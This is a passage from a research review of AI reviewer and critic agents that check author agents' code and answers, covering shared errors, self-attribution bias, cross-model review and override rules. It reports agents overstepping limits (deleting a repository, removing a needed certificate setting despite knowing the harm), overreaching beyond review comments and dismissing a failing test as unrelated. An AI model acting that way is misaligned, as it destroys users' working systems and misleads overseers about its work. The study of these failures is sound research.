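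This rate matters for a reviewer that works out its own answer and compares it with the author's, because it approves a wrong answer only if it made the same mistake. Suppose the reviewer also gets half of the author's missed questions wrong. If their wrong answers match 60% of the time, it approves 30% of the author's errors, compared with about 17% if they matched only by chance. Kim and colleagues simulated this kind of judge by using one model's answers as the answer key for the others. The judges overrated models that were less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company, because they accepted the errors they shared. They underrated more accurate models because they sometimes marked correct answers wrong. This can look like self-preference even when the judge doesn't favor the other model's style.

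Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture agreed on wrong answers more often. So did more accurate models, even after the researchers adjusted for these factors. Kim and colleagues report that Goel and colleagues (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and that this similarity biases models used as judges. The measure Goel and colleagues used also accounts for the probability a model gives to each option. Errors in the answer key could explain part of the link between accuracy and shared errors, because when the key is wrong, two accurate models that agree on the true answer count as sharing an error.

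Agreement on wrong answers was even higher in the benchmark *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), where models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. This comparison slightly favors the single model, since a user does not know in advance which model will do best. But if the models' average score was 75%, for instance, the vote would have scored about 98% with independent errors.

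### N-version programming with language models

Code allows a finer comparison, because tests show where each program fails. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models solve 224 contest problems in five programming languages with three kinds of prompt. They discarded programs that failed basic tests and checked which other tests each pair of programs failed. If two programs each fail 4 out of 10 tests, chance alone predicts 1.6 shared failures. On ordinary inputs, shared failures exceeded chance by an average of 2.04 standard deviations. This is a large overlap, because the maximum for ten tests is 3, which occurs when two programs fail exactly the same ones.

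A majority vote among three or five programs achieved 43% to 44% of the improvement expected if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from one model, this fell to 27% for three programs and 24% for five. Changing the programming language made less difference than changing the model, and changing the prompt made almost no difference, even when it asked for an unconventional solution. Developers who create a reviewer by giving the author's model a new role description may therefore get one that makes the same mistakes as the author, though reviewing code is a different task from writing it.

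Nogueira and colleagues also found that the tests failed by stronger models overlapped less, which seems to contradict Kim and colleagues. GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash had an overlap score of only 0.80, while two weaker models, Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-Coder-v2, had 2.40. But the studies measured different things. A multiple-choice question has only a few wrong answers, and models that lack the relevant fact may all choose the same one, whereas a program can go wrong in many ways. Twelve models are also a small sample, so it remains unclear whether models' errors become more alike as the models improve.

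In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with agents instead of students. They gave the original missile specification to five agent tools running 23 models and asked for programs in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 admission tests.

| Result over one million inputs | Students, 1986 | Agents, 2026 |
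|---|---|---|
| Versions tested | 27 | 48 |
| Versions that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Average failures of a single version | about 700 | 387 |
| Inputs on which two or more versions failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected under independence | about 126 | about 115 |
| Average failures of a three-version vote | about 40 | 131 |

The agents' programs failed less often than the students', but voting cut their failures by a factor of only about 3, compared with about 17 for the students' programs. This comparison is approximate because the two experiments generated their random inputs differently. Much of the agents' gain came from outvoting a single bad version that failed 10,469 times, while the other 47 versions averaged about 173 failures.

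Most of the remaining failures came from one mistake. Two of the program's conditions ask whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but for a long, flat triangle this is much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. Versions written by different tools in different languages failed on exactly the same inputs. The three-version votes that failed at all did so on about 416 inputs on average, and never on more than 419. Voting had removed most of the individual mistakes but had almost no effect on the shared one. A reviewer agent that would have calculated the same circle has little reason to object to that calculation in an author's code.

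Ron and colleagues still consider voting worthwhile, because 68% of the three-version combinations never failed, compared with 56% of the single versions. Their evidence comes from one specification, which has been public since the 1980s. The models' training data may have included earlier solutions, which could be the source of some of the mistakes.

### Reviewers that raise the same points

Researchers have also measured how much reviewers' findings overlap. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, found a 52% overlap between separate sessions of one model, compared with 37% to 46% between different models. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, had agents running GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro review the manuscripts of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, and compared these reviews with the original referees'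 reports. They split the reviews into single criticisms and counted two as overlapping if both were the same objection to the same part of the paper. The criticisms overlapped in about 21% of pairs from two AI reviewers, about 3% of pairs from two human reviewers, and about 5% of pairs from a human and an AI reviewer.

The 45 scientists who rated the criticisms judged 60% of GPT-5.2's to be correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48% for the best-rated human reviewer of each paper. But adding more AI reviewers helped less than their individual quality would suggest. One AI reviewer raised about 27% of the points that a human reviewer had made, and three together raised about 46%. Three would have raised about 61% if each had found those points independently.

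The set-up may explain part of the overlap between the AI reviewers. All three had the same instructions and could make at most five criticisms, which probably steered them towards the most obvious problems. The human reviewers had no such limit and may have had different specialities. Overlap also doesn't necessarily mean error, since two reviewers can report the same real flaw. The scientists' comments are better evidence of shared blind spots. They revealed 16 recurring weaknesses of AI reviewers that the human reviewers did not share, including limited knowledge of how particular subfields work and a tendency to lose track of material spread across several files. All three AI reviewers could therefore miss the same error in the supplementary files.

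## Ways to make a reviewer independent of the author

An author and a reviewer tend to miss the same things when they share knowledge, assumptions or evidence. A developer who wants an independent reviewer can therefore give it a separate conversation from the author's, or different information, a different model, different instructions or different evidence. The table shows how each choice could affect the review of the median function, whose author did not know that the server log records a timed-out request as −1.

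| What is separate | Error this can expose | Error this can leave |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | The author concluded that every log entry is a valid time, and a review in the same conversation would start from that conclusion | The reviewer runs on the same model and does not know about −1 either |
| Information | A comment in the code claims that the data are clean, and a reviewer that never sees the comment has no reason to believe it | A reviewer that never sees the request cannot notice that the user wanted a different statistic |
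| Model | Another model may know that logs often use −1 for a missing value | Both models lack the same fact |
| Instructions | A reviewer with orders to look for impossible values asks what a negative time would mean | Instructions to look harder add no knowledge of this particular log |
| Evidence | The reviewer opens the log and finds the −1 entries | The part of the log it opens contains no timed-out requests |

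Experiments rarely change only one aspect of a reviewer's independence. For instance, a reviewer that uses a different model from the author almost always works in a new conversation too, so an improvement may come from either change.

### A new conversation

When an agent reviews code in the conversation where it wrote the code, its earlier reasoning is still part of its input. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, measured how this affects its judgment. Models wrote patches for SWE-bench software issues and rated each patch from 0 to 10, and tests showed which patches worked. The researchers calculated the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen faulty one (0.5 for guessing, 1 for perfect separation). The AUROC was 0.99 when the patch appeared in a new conversation, 0.92 when the model had written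 it in its previous turn, and 0.89 when the model wrote and rated it in a single response. The ratings of faulty patches seemed to rise more than those of working ones.

An AUROC of 0.99 means that the model rarely rated a faulty patch above a working one, so the size of the effect may not carry over to code whose faults are harder to see. The bias appeared only when the patch was in the model's own part of the conversation, and it was strongest when the model had really generated the patch. Telling the model that it had written the patch was not enough. Such labels can still matter in other tasks. In *Who Flips?* (2026), seven models that received arguments against their answers changed those answers 7.1 percentage points more often, on average, when the prompt attributed the argument to the model's own earlier output.

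Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, tested the simplest remedy, opening a new session and pasting in only the finished work. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, all in Korean, and planted five errors in each. For example, one function counted Saturdays as business days, and one script credited the wrong company with inventing a protocol. The same model reviewed the 30 artifacts under four conditions, three times each.

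Song scored the reviews by F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a reviewer makes four objections, two of them right, to a text with five errors. Its precision is 50%, its recall is 40% and its F1 is about 44%. F1 is low whenever either rate is low, so a reviewer cannot raise it by objecting to everything. Song counted an objection as right only if it matched a planted error. A reviewer lost precision when it found a real flaw that nobody had planted, so all the scores understate how well the reviewers did.

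Reviews in a new session had an F1 of 28.6%, not significantly different from the 27.1% for reviews in the original session. A second review in the original session had an F1 of 21.7%, significantly lower than that of reviews in a new session.

In the first version of the paper, Song claimed that the new session ranked first in all three runs. A later check of the records showed that it came first in only one, with an F1 of 37.2%, followed by 25.0% and 23.7%. Song also discarded one run of same-session reviews, because 92% of its objections appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files. That run scored 19.4%, and including it would have made the new session's advantage significant. The raw output of the remaining Claude reviews no longer exists, so nobody can verify those either.

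The conditions also differed in ways other than the conversation. The new session did not contain the original request. Its reviews were often in English, whereas the same-session reviews were in Korean, and the scoring program compared keywords with Korean descriptions of the errors. The program may therefore have missed some of the new session's correct objections. The experiment gives developers some reason to avoid asking twice in one conversation, but little reason to expect a new session alone to help much.

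Reviewing the draft in new conversations did not catch every error in Song's own paper. One new session found 15 errors, including numbers in the abstract that did not match the tables. Another session concentrated on the references and found wrong or invented author names in 7 of the 15 entries. Both sessions missed some figures that the draft attributed to Tsui's paper on the self-correction blind spot but that do not appear in it. Song removed these after checking every citation against its source.

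### A different model

Song extended the experiment in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, adding GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models as reviewers of the same 30 artifacts. With the earlier reviews, this made 900 sessions. The table gives the F1 scores, in percent, for reviews in a new session.

| Reviewer | Sees the request and the work | Sees only the work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (also the author) | 23.8 | 28.6 |
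| GPT-5.4 | 32.3 | 32.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.8 | 29.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.0 | 27.0 |

GPT-5.4 scored highest, though not significantly higher than Claude's 28.6%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cheapest of the four, scored no higher than Claude had in its original conversation.

Combining reviews from two different models made more difference. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4, both done without the request, together found 85 of the 150 planted errors (56.7%), while two reviews by Claude found 64 (42.7%). However, GPT-5.4 may be a better reviewer, since it found 64 errors in a single review, as many as Claude found in two. On the 29 artifacts with complete results, the mixed pair found 56.6% of the errors and two GPT-5.4 reviews found 52.4%, a difference that was not significant. Across runs, mixed pairs found between 44.7% and 56.7% of the errors, and pairs of Claude reviews found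 between 30.0% and 42.7%.

Claude and GPT-5.4 still tended to miss the same errors. If their misses had been independent, their two reviews together would have caught about 64% of the errors rather than 56.7%. Adding a review by Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the total only to 58.0%.

Using a different model as the reviewer seemed to help most with documents. On the tutorials, all conditions with outside reviewers scored 30.1% to 42.1%, while those with Claude reviewers scored 17.4% to 24.5%. On code, Claude in a new session did best. Language probably does not explain the gap on tutorials, because Claude's same-session reviews were in Korean and scored no higher than 22.3%. Song did not test these differences for significance.

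Outside reviewers also make their own errors. A keyword search of their 1,995 false alarms found 136 in which the reviewer claimed that a feature or tool did not exist. A model with older training data could easily make this mistake about a recent tool.

Song's evidence for using a second model has further weaknesses. GPT-5.4 ran inside an agent program that could read files, and Song has no record of which files it could access, although none of GPT-5.4's objections mention the list of planted errors. Song is also the sole author of both papers, and the earlier one has not been peer reviewed.

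*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested every pairing of Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex GPT-5.5 on 116 programming-contest problems. The reviewer read the problem and the draft, then returned a final program, but could not run code. The table gives the percentage of programs that passed hidden tests.

| Author of the draft | No review | Review by Claude | Review by Codex |
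|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4 | 91.4 | 82.8 |
| Codex GPT-5.5 | 71.6 | 89.7 | 84.5 |

Using a different model as the reviewer produced both the largest gain and the only loss. Claude repaired 26 of Codex's failed drafts and broke 5 working ones, while Codex repaired 3 of Claude's and broke 13. Codex once replaced a working program for computing moving medians with one that failed.

A difference in the models' ability explains the pattern better than a benefit from diversity. Claude solved 91.4% of the problems alone, and having it review Codex's drafts instead gave a slightly worse result at almost twice the cost. Codex gained 12.9 points by reviewing its own drafts, so a reviewer that was both different and stronger added only about 5 more. Some repairs were also trivial, and one only removed formatting marks around the program so that the evaluator could read it. In Tanveer's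 study, a reviewer from another model family needed 2.3 rejections for each useful repair, compared with 6.6 for self-review. Tanveer also attributes this advantage to the reviewer's capability.

These studies do not show how much a different model of equal ability would add. An experiment could measure this by taking two models that review equally well and comparing pairs of reviews from one model with pairs made up of one review from each.

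### A critic that can run the work

Running the work can give a reviewer information that neither it nor the author had. Zhang and colleagues tested a critic that starts in a new session and runs its own checks. They compared it with three ways of making the author check its own work. *Initial instructions* tell the author to run its work before finishing. *Reminders* repeat this while it works, usually after it edits a file. *Completion gates* stop the author when it tries to finish, or shortly before its time runs out, and either ask for another check or declare the work incomplete.

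The researchers tested 17 designs with seven coding models on about 30 tasks from each benchmark. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, and the cost as a multiple of an unchecked run's cost. The cost includes the author's revisions.

| Method | Terminal-Bench | Cost | SWE-bench Verified | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial instructions (2 designs) | +1.2 to +3.3 | 1.03–1.08 | −1.1 to +3.9 | 0.93–0.94 |
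| Reminders (3 designs) | +3.5 to +5.4 | 0.90–1.12 | −0.3 to +3.6 | 0.85–0.89 |
| Completion gates (8 designs) | +0.7 to +6.0 | 1.60–1.76 for gates that reject the work | −0.5 to +6.2 | 1.48–1.56 for gates that reject the work |
| Separate critic (4 designs) | +5.9 to +9.5 | 1.13–1.25 | +3.9 to +6.6 | 1.00–1.04 |

The critic was cheap partly because it ran on Qwen3.7-Plus, whose output costs less than a quarter as much as output from Qwen3.7-Max, one of the author models. The saving might be smaller if the critic cost as much as the author.

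On SWE-bench Verified, the best gate improved results almost as much as the best critic. This gate sent every author a message that an automated check had found the task incomplete, without running any check. Part of the critic's benefit may therefore come from making the author keep working, whatever the critic finds.

One task required a search pattern for dates in log lines that also contain an IP address. The author, MiniMax-M2.5, tested its pattern and declared it finished. The critic then tried a line with the date before the address, which the pattern missed. The author fixed the pattern and passed. But in another run, the same model found the same error by itself after a gate rejected its work without giving a reason. A critic that reports the failing case saves the author this search. On Terminal-Bench, authors typically took another 12 to 19 steps after a rejection without a reason.

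In another task, Qwen3.7-Max rewrote a COBOL program in Python, compared some outputs and declared success. The critic tried a transaction that pushed an account balance below zero. The Python program wrote a minus sign that the original leaves out, which made the record one character too long. The author could have run this test too, so the critic's advantage came from choosing a different case rather than from having access to tools.

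A critic without permission to change the files also avoids a danger of self-checking, which is that an author can damage its work while testing it. In one case, an author agent instructed to test its work deleted a repository to prepare for another test. This removed a component the task required, and the final result failed. The same model passed without the instructions.

The study does not show whether a critic should run on a different model from the author. Qwen3.7-Plus reviewed all seven authors, two of which were also Qwen models. Averaged over the four critic designs, the Qwen authors gained 12.6 points on Terminal-Bench and the others gained 5.7. On SWE-bench Verified, however, the Qwen authors gained 2.6 points and the others gained 6.5. The Qwen authors also gained more than 10 points on Terminal-Bench from reminders, which involve no critic, so sharing a model family with the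 critic probably explains little of their large gains there.

Four critics running Qwen3.7-Plus in separate sessions raised average accuracy on Terminal-Bench to 65.8%, compared with 62.7% for one critic, at 1.33 times the total cost. The critics could choose different tests, but all of them would miss an error that Qwen3.7-Plus cannot recognise.

### What the reviewer sees and looks for

Developers often try to make a reviewer independent by showing it less of the author's work. *Apodex 1.1* (2026), a developer's report on an agent system, argues that a verifier easily adopts the author's assumptions if it receives the whole record of the author's work, and that a verifier asked to solve the task again may produce a second chain of errors. The system therefore gives the verifier one specific claim with its evidence and has it search for a counterexample. The argument for this design is plausible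 but needs testing.

Song's results weakly support withholding the request from the reviewer. F1 was higher without it for Claude and both Gemini models, but not for GPT-5.4. Claude's gain of 4.8 points was not significant across the three runs, and Song did not test the other models' differences. Gemini 2.5 Flash's gain shrinks from 3.0 points to 0.9 if failed sessions count as reviews that found nothing. The experiment's design also favours withholding the request, because the errors were planted in finished work and a reviewer could probably find most of them without it. Real work can fail to do what the user asked even when it has no internal faults.

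Zhang and colleagues gave every critic the task and the author's changes. Some critics also saw the full trajectory, which includes the author's reasoning, messages and actions. *Task-first* critics based their checks on the requirements, and *claim-guided* critics also tried to disprove the author's claims and assumptions.

The researchers added a third benchmark, VisualBench, with 18 tasks such as games and interactive 3D scenes. Human raters compared each result with an unchecked one without knowing which was which. The score is the percentage of comparisons won minus the percentage lost. All the critics on VisualBench were claim-guided.

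| Benchmark and critic | Changes only | Full trajectory |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench, task-first | +6.9 | +9.5 |
| Terminal-Bench, claim-guided | +5.9 | +8.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified, task-first | +6.6 | +3.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified, claim-guided | +5.1 | +6.1 |
| VisualBench | +21.2 | +13.2 |
| VisualBench, critic must view the result | +23.8 | +21.6 |

Giving the critic the author's trajectory helped on Terminal-Bench, hurt on VisualBench and had mixed effects on SWE-bench Verified. These results do not support a general rule that reviewers should see less. The type of task may explain the difference. A command-line task can leave results scattered across a machine, and the critic can use the trajectory to find them. A game is often a single file that the critic can open and try, so the trajectory adds little except the author's assumptions. The critic was prompted to treat every claim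 in the trajectory as unproven, which may have limited the harm. Reading the trajectory also made the critic 29% to 43% more expensive on the two coding benchmarks.

One author model, Qwen3.8-Max, inflated the average gains on VisualBench by improving 71 to 92 points, perhaps because its unchecked results were often broken. For the other six models, showing the critic only the changes still worked better than showing it the trajectory, with average gains of about 11 points versus 4, or 13 versus 10 when the critic had to view the result.

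The choice between task-first and claim-guided instructions mattered less. Task-first critics did about one point better on Terminal-Bench. On SWE-bench Verified, they did 1.5 points better when they saw only the changes and 2.2 points worse when they saw the trajectory. Instructions can still change what a reviewer reports. Song had three models audit two software libraries from the perspectives of an attacker, a defender and a system architect. Findings overlapped by about 23% on average when one model took two different perspectives, and by about 15% when two models took the same perspective. But nobody checked whether the findings were real, so the low overlap may partly reflect different false alarms.

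Instructions had a larger effect when they also gave the critic new evidence. On VisualBench, Zhang and colleagues gave some critics a viewing tool and required them to look at the finished result, operate it if it was interactive, and look again. This raised the score by 8.4 points for critics that saw the full trajectory. A critic that reads an animation's code may accept it as correct, but two screenshots taken several seconds apart will show whether anything moves.

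## How author agents respond to right and wrong criticism

A reviewer's objection affects the final result only through the author agent's response, which can take four forms. A *repair* turns wrong work into correct work, and *damage* turns correct work into wrong work. A *miscorrection* replaces one wrong answer with another. For example, an author told that its median function fails on even-length lists might change it to return the lower of the two middle values instead of their mean. The author can also make *no change*, which is a mistake if the objection was right and the best response if it was wrong.

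### One author and three reviewers

Tanveer counted these responses in the experiment on 100 olympiad mathematics problems. The author agent, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, solved each problem once. Three reviewers judged the same solutions: the author agent's own model, gpt-oss-20b from another model family, and Llama-3.1-8B, which could solve almost none of the problems. The author agent revised each rejected solution once.

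| | Self-review | gpt-oss-20b | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 85% | 56% | 4% |
| Correct solutions rejected | 18 of 52 (35%) | 1 of 52 (2%) | 0 of 52 |
| Repairs | 9 | 12 | 0 |
| Damage | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Miscorrections | 23 | 12 | 0 |
| No change to a wrong answer | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| No change to a correct answer | 15 | 1 | 0 |
| Final accuracy (52% without review) | 58% | 64% | 52% |

Only the 12-point gain with gpt-oss-20b was statistically significant. The counts supply all four rates in the formula for a review round. For self-review, f is 18/52, d is 3/18, r is 41/48 and g is 9/41, so

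final accuracy = 0.52 × (1 − 18/52 × 3/18) + 0.48 × 41/48 × 9/41 = 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58

For gpt-oss-20b, the loss is zero and the repairs add 0.12, which gives 0.64.

Self-review did little harm because the author ignored 15 of its 18 false rejections. If the author had followed all 18 and made the same number of repairs, d would be 1 and accuracy would have fallen to 0.34 + 0.09, or 43%. If it had followed half of them, accuracy would have been 52%, the same as without review. An author that followed every false rejection would presumably also have acted on the nine correct rejections that this one ignored. At its actual success rate on wrong answers, that would have added two or three repairs, bringing accuracy to about 46%.

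Tanveer stresses that all three correct answers the author agent changed became wrong, but any change to a correct numerical answer makes it wrong. An author agent that rewrites a correct function may produce another correct function, so d can be lower for code even when the agent always complies with criticism.

The experiment is a small pilot with one author agent and one round of revision. The reviewers saw only the last 2,000 characters of each solution, which may have hidden some errors and made some correct solutions look incomplete. A rate limit cut off 16% of gpt-oss-20b's reviews, and Tanveer counted these as acceptances, so the model's recall may be higher than 56%. The difference in final accuracy between gpt-oss-20b and self-review was not significant either (p = 0.238).

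### Revisions that are still wrong

*Detection Without Correction* (Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade, 2026) examined revised answers in 14 combinations of model, benchmark and method (self-review or a debate among three agents). Between 53% and 94% of the revised answers were wrong. The lowest figure came from Gemini 2.5 Flash debating difficult science questions, and the highest from the very small Llama-3.2-1B debating school mathematics. The paper counts any changed answer as a "detection", whether or not anyone had found an error, so these figures don't show how often an author fails after a correct objection. In Tanveer's experiment, the comparable shares were 74% with self-review and 50% with gpt-oss-20b.

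Review can raise accuracy even when most revised answers are wrong, because replacing one wrong answer with another leaves the score unchanged. When copies of GPT-4.1 debated competition mathematics problems, 84% of the changed answers were wrong, but accuracy rose from 36.7% to 45.2%.

Damage does lower accuracy, and the 53% to 94% range includes both damage and miscorrection. Nilayam and colleagues say that fewer than 2% of changes started from a correct answer, but one of their own results is hard to reconcile with this. GPT-4.1 changed 21.7% of its answers to science questions during self-review, and 34% of the new answers were right, which should have raised accuracy by about 7 points. Accuracy instead fell by 2 points, so the model must have lost about 9 points from answers that were originally correct. Answers that the scoring program could not read may explain part of this loss, but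 they made up less than 6% of the total.

### Correct work under false accusation

An author agent can do more damage when it has permission to change files and services. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 recent models on 365 tasks in the coding harness Claude Code. Each scored run started from work known to be correct. The agent then encountered a claim, in a message or a file, that this work had caused a later problem. The claim named no remedy. The workspace contained evidence supporting the work, but the conclusive evidence was on systems the agent could not reach. The right response was to leave the work alone and ask for the missing evidence.

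In one task, an infrastructure leader blamed an approved certificate setting for a certificate mismatch on a website. No replacement certificate existed, so removing the setting would stop secure connections to the site. GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged this and removed the setting anyway. To measure the harm, the researchers replayed 60 connection attempts, all of which fail without the setting.

The share of runs in which an agent damaged correct work ranged from 12.5% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 60.1% for MiniMax-M2.7, with Claude Opus 5 at 19.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 48.2%. Weaker models mostly accepted the blame and then made a destructive change. Stronger models often cited the evidence for the existing work before damaging it, as Claude Sonnet 5 did in more than half of its few damaging runs. Agents were not clearly less likely to damage work they had just built and checked. They used evidence to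 defend it less often than they did for work inherited with saved records, though the average harm was slightly lower.

Every accusation in this benchmark was false, so an agent that ignored all criticism would have a damage rate of zero. The rates therefore don't show how well these models respond to valid complaints. The accusations also came from colleagues, managers and project files rather than from reviewer agents, and author agents may treat criticism from reviewer agents differently.

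### Fixes that go beyond the comment

An author can also damage working code in response to a reasonable comment. Imbue's *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026) describes trials on software issues from SWE-bench Pro in which an implementer agent wrote the code, a reviewer commented on it and a separate fixer acted on the comments. The average score did not change significantly, and more than 70% of trials ended with the same score as before the review. Some fixes made improvements that the tests did not measure, such as removing repeated initialisation.

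To test whether review damages correct code, Imbue took 15 tasks in which the code already passed every test. The reviewer commented on eight of them, mostly to ask for more tests, and the code for one of the eight got worse. In the review-round formula, f would be 8/15 and d would be 1/8. Most of the comments were not false, but the formula counts any comment that leads an author to reopen correct work.

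In one case involving colour values, Claude Opus wrote a correct fix, and the reviewer asked only for more tests. Claude Sonnet, a weaker model acting as the fixer, added the tests but also rewrote the rounding calculation. An existing test then failed, and Sonnet dismissed the failure as unrelated to its changes. Imbue calls this kind of unrequested change *overreach*.

Longer comments made overreach worse. Sonnet changed an average of 46 lines after reading full comments with the reviewer's reasoning, and 19 after reading summaries. Opus changed 11 lines with full comments and 9 with summaries. In one task, Sonnet read a summary and fixed three reported problems by changing four lines, and the code still passed 16 of 17 tests. After reading the full comments, it changed 113 lines in eight files, and the code passed only 8 tests.

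Imbue first told the fixer to fix the issues identified in the review, then tried prompts that let it skip any fix it was not confident about. The new prompts reduced Sonnet's overreach and eliminated its worst failures, while Opus behaved much as before. Imbue does not report how many useful fixes Sonnet skipped as a result.

### Resistance to correct feedback

Author agents also fail to act on correct criticism. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models up to ten attempts at each question. After each wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini, which could see the correct answer, explained the mistake without revealing the answer. Accuracy rose quickly over the first two to four rounds and then levelled off below what the models could have reached by using all the feedback.

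When a model classified the questions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet never solved on four benchmarks, it attributed between 63% and 100% of the failures to Claude not using clear and accurate feedback. Human annotators agreed with 96% of a sample of its labels. Jiang and colleagues call this resistance, but the category also includes cases where a model tried to follow the feedback but could not. A model's initial confidence and its likely familiarity with the subject did not predict the problem. Making the model generate 25 answers and discard those it had already tried helped, but did not eliminate the problem.

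Feedback is still useful on average. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compared revisions made with and without feedback. In naturalistic examples, a large model resolved 89% of issues with feedback and 70% without it, while a small model resolved 53% and 26%.

### Deciding who prevails

A harness needs a rule for disagreements between author and reviewer. It can leave the decision to the author, let the reviewer block the work until it approves, or let the reviewer override the author only with evidence that a program can check.

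*Precise but Uncoupled* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared two systems that resemble the first two rules, using gpt-oss-120b on 4,181 olympiad problems. In one, a reviewer advised a solver, which could keep its answer. In the other, three agents discussed a shared answer and all had to approve it before submission.

| | Advisory reviewer | Unanimous approval |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings that pointed to a real error | 86.1% | 64.4% |
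| Useful criticism that changed the next answer | 33.6% | 93.5% |
| Correct answers kept after a false warning | 92% | 71% |
| Final accuracy | 85.2% | 89.2% |

Requiring unanimous approval made both right and wrong criticism harder to ignore. It produced better results here despite less reliable warnings, but it generated about 50% more text. The systems also differed in how the agents communicated, so the approval rule may not explain the whole gain. On easier problems, where more first answers are correct, following false warnings would do more harm. The 43% in Tanveer's experiment shows how harmful a veto could be if the reviewer often rejects correct work and the author has to keep changing its answer to get approval.

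When the advisory system required the solver to acknowledge each criticism, accuracy fell to 82.5% and useful criticism changed only 17.5% of answers. The solver could meet the requirement by writing a sentence, without changing its answer.

If the author has the final say, it needs a way to tell good criticism from bad. *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (Bui, 2026) found that telling the author to stand firm makes it reject valid hints too. In Bui's method, before the author reads any feedback, it lists its main claims, the checks behind them and its confidence in each. When it is confident in a claim, it responds to a vague complaint by keeping the work and asking which case failed, and to a specific one by checking the reported failure before making changes. It fixes a claim without this check only if the complaint is specific and it was already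 unsure of the claim.

In one set of reviews, mistaken criticism led author agents to break 8.9% to 28.4% of correct patches across five Gemini models. This fell to between 0% and 0.2% when the agents listed their earlier checks before reading the criticism. Writing the list afterwards helped very little, which suggests that criticism affects how an agent judges its earlier checks. Bui works at Google and tested only Google's models. The strongest model, Gemini 4.0 Argon, did slightly worse with the list when reviewing professional reports, though that test had only 20 scenarios.

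In *Paper Pilot* (2026), a system for writing scientific manuscripts, the person who owns the manuscript can overrule the reviewer agent. They must do so if the agent's feedback contradicts evidence they supplied or misrepresents a cited source.

Ali (2026), in *Who May Overrule the Agent?*, tested the rule that requires evidence. An author agent proposed one of seven policies or project portfolios. The choice had to be the best option that satisfied a fixed constraint, such as a budget limit. Under *broad override*, the reviewer's recommendation always became final. Under an *evidence gate*, it became final only if a program confirmed that the author agent's proposal broke the constraint and the recommendation did not. Ali applied both rules to the same reviews, so only the reviewer's authority differed. The table shows how many percentage points the gate added to the share of best choices.

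| Task and model | Proposal already best | Proposal broke the constraint | Proposal allowed but not best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policies, Qwen3-8B | +88.5 | 0.0 | −2.1 |
| Policies, Mistral-Small-24B | +88.5 | 0.0 | −6.3 |
| Portfolios, Qwen3-8B | +59.4 | −2.1 | −51.0 |
| Portfolios, Mistral-Small-24B | +40.6 | 0.0 | −87.5 |

On the policy tasks, broad override replaced 85 of 96 correct proposals with worse ones, and the gate replaced none. The gate necessarily protects correct proposals and blocks improvements to allowed ones, so the experiment's contribution is to measure the size of these effects. Among portfolios that satisfied the constraint, the gate did better on average than broad override only if more than 46% (Qwen) or 68% (Mistral) were already the best choice. For policies, the thresholds were 2% (Qwen) and 7% (Mistral).

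Ali also let the reviewer keep, replace or escalate each proposal. Qwen kept all 48 correct proposals, but also kept 19 of the 48 that broke the constraint. Mistral replaced all 48 correct proposals with worse choices. These are small models choosing from tables, but the result suggests that developers cannot rely on a prompt to limit a reviewer's interventions.

Mao and colleagues applied a similar evidence requirement to the author agent. Prompting agents not to undo verified work without new evidence they could check in the workspace reduced the share of runs with damage from 41.9% to 13.2%, averaged over two models in four harnesses. The share fell to 11.9% when the harness blocked irreversible actions until the agent cited such evidence or a user reconfirmed the action. Since all the accusations were false, the experiment does not show how many necessary repairs these rules would prevent.

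If reviewers were required to give evidence, a reviewer of the median function could supply the list 10, 20, 30, 40, which the harness can run. It could not supply a similar test for an objection that the code is hard to read. Ali suggests letting reviewers override authors when a program can confirm a violation and sending other disagreements to a vote, a person or a more expensive check, but did not test this approach.

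## Models trained to criticise, compared with prompted reviewers

Most of the reviewers in the experiments above were general-purpose models prompted to review, and the quality of their reviews depended on abilities the models already had. Developers can also train a model specifically to criticise, by rewarding it for finding real defects and penalising it for inventing them. How well this works depends mostly on how the reward is calculated.

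### One round of training

Training starts with work whose defects are known. Suppose the training set contains a median function, labelled as wrong for even-length lists. The critic model writes four reviews of the function, and a program scores each review against the label.

| Review | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports the even-length error | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Reports the error and wrongly claims that the sorting is broken | 50% | 100% | 0.67 |
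| Only claims that the sorting is broken | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Reports no problem | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The average score is 0.42. The training program adjusts the model to make reviews like the two above the average more likely and reviews like the other two less likely. It repeats this process, called reinforcement learning, for thousands of pieces of work.

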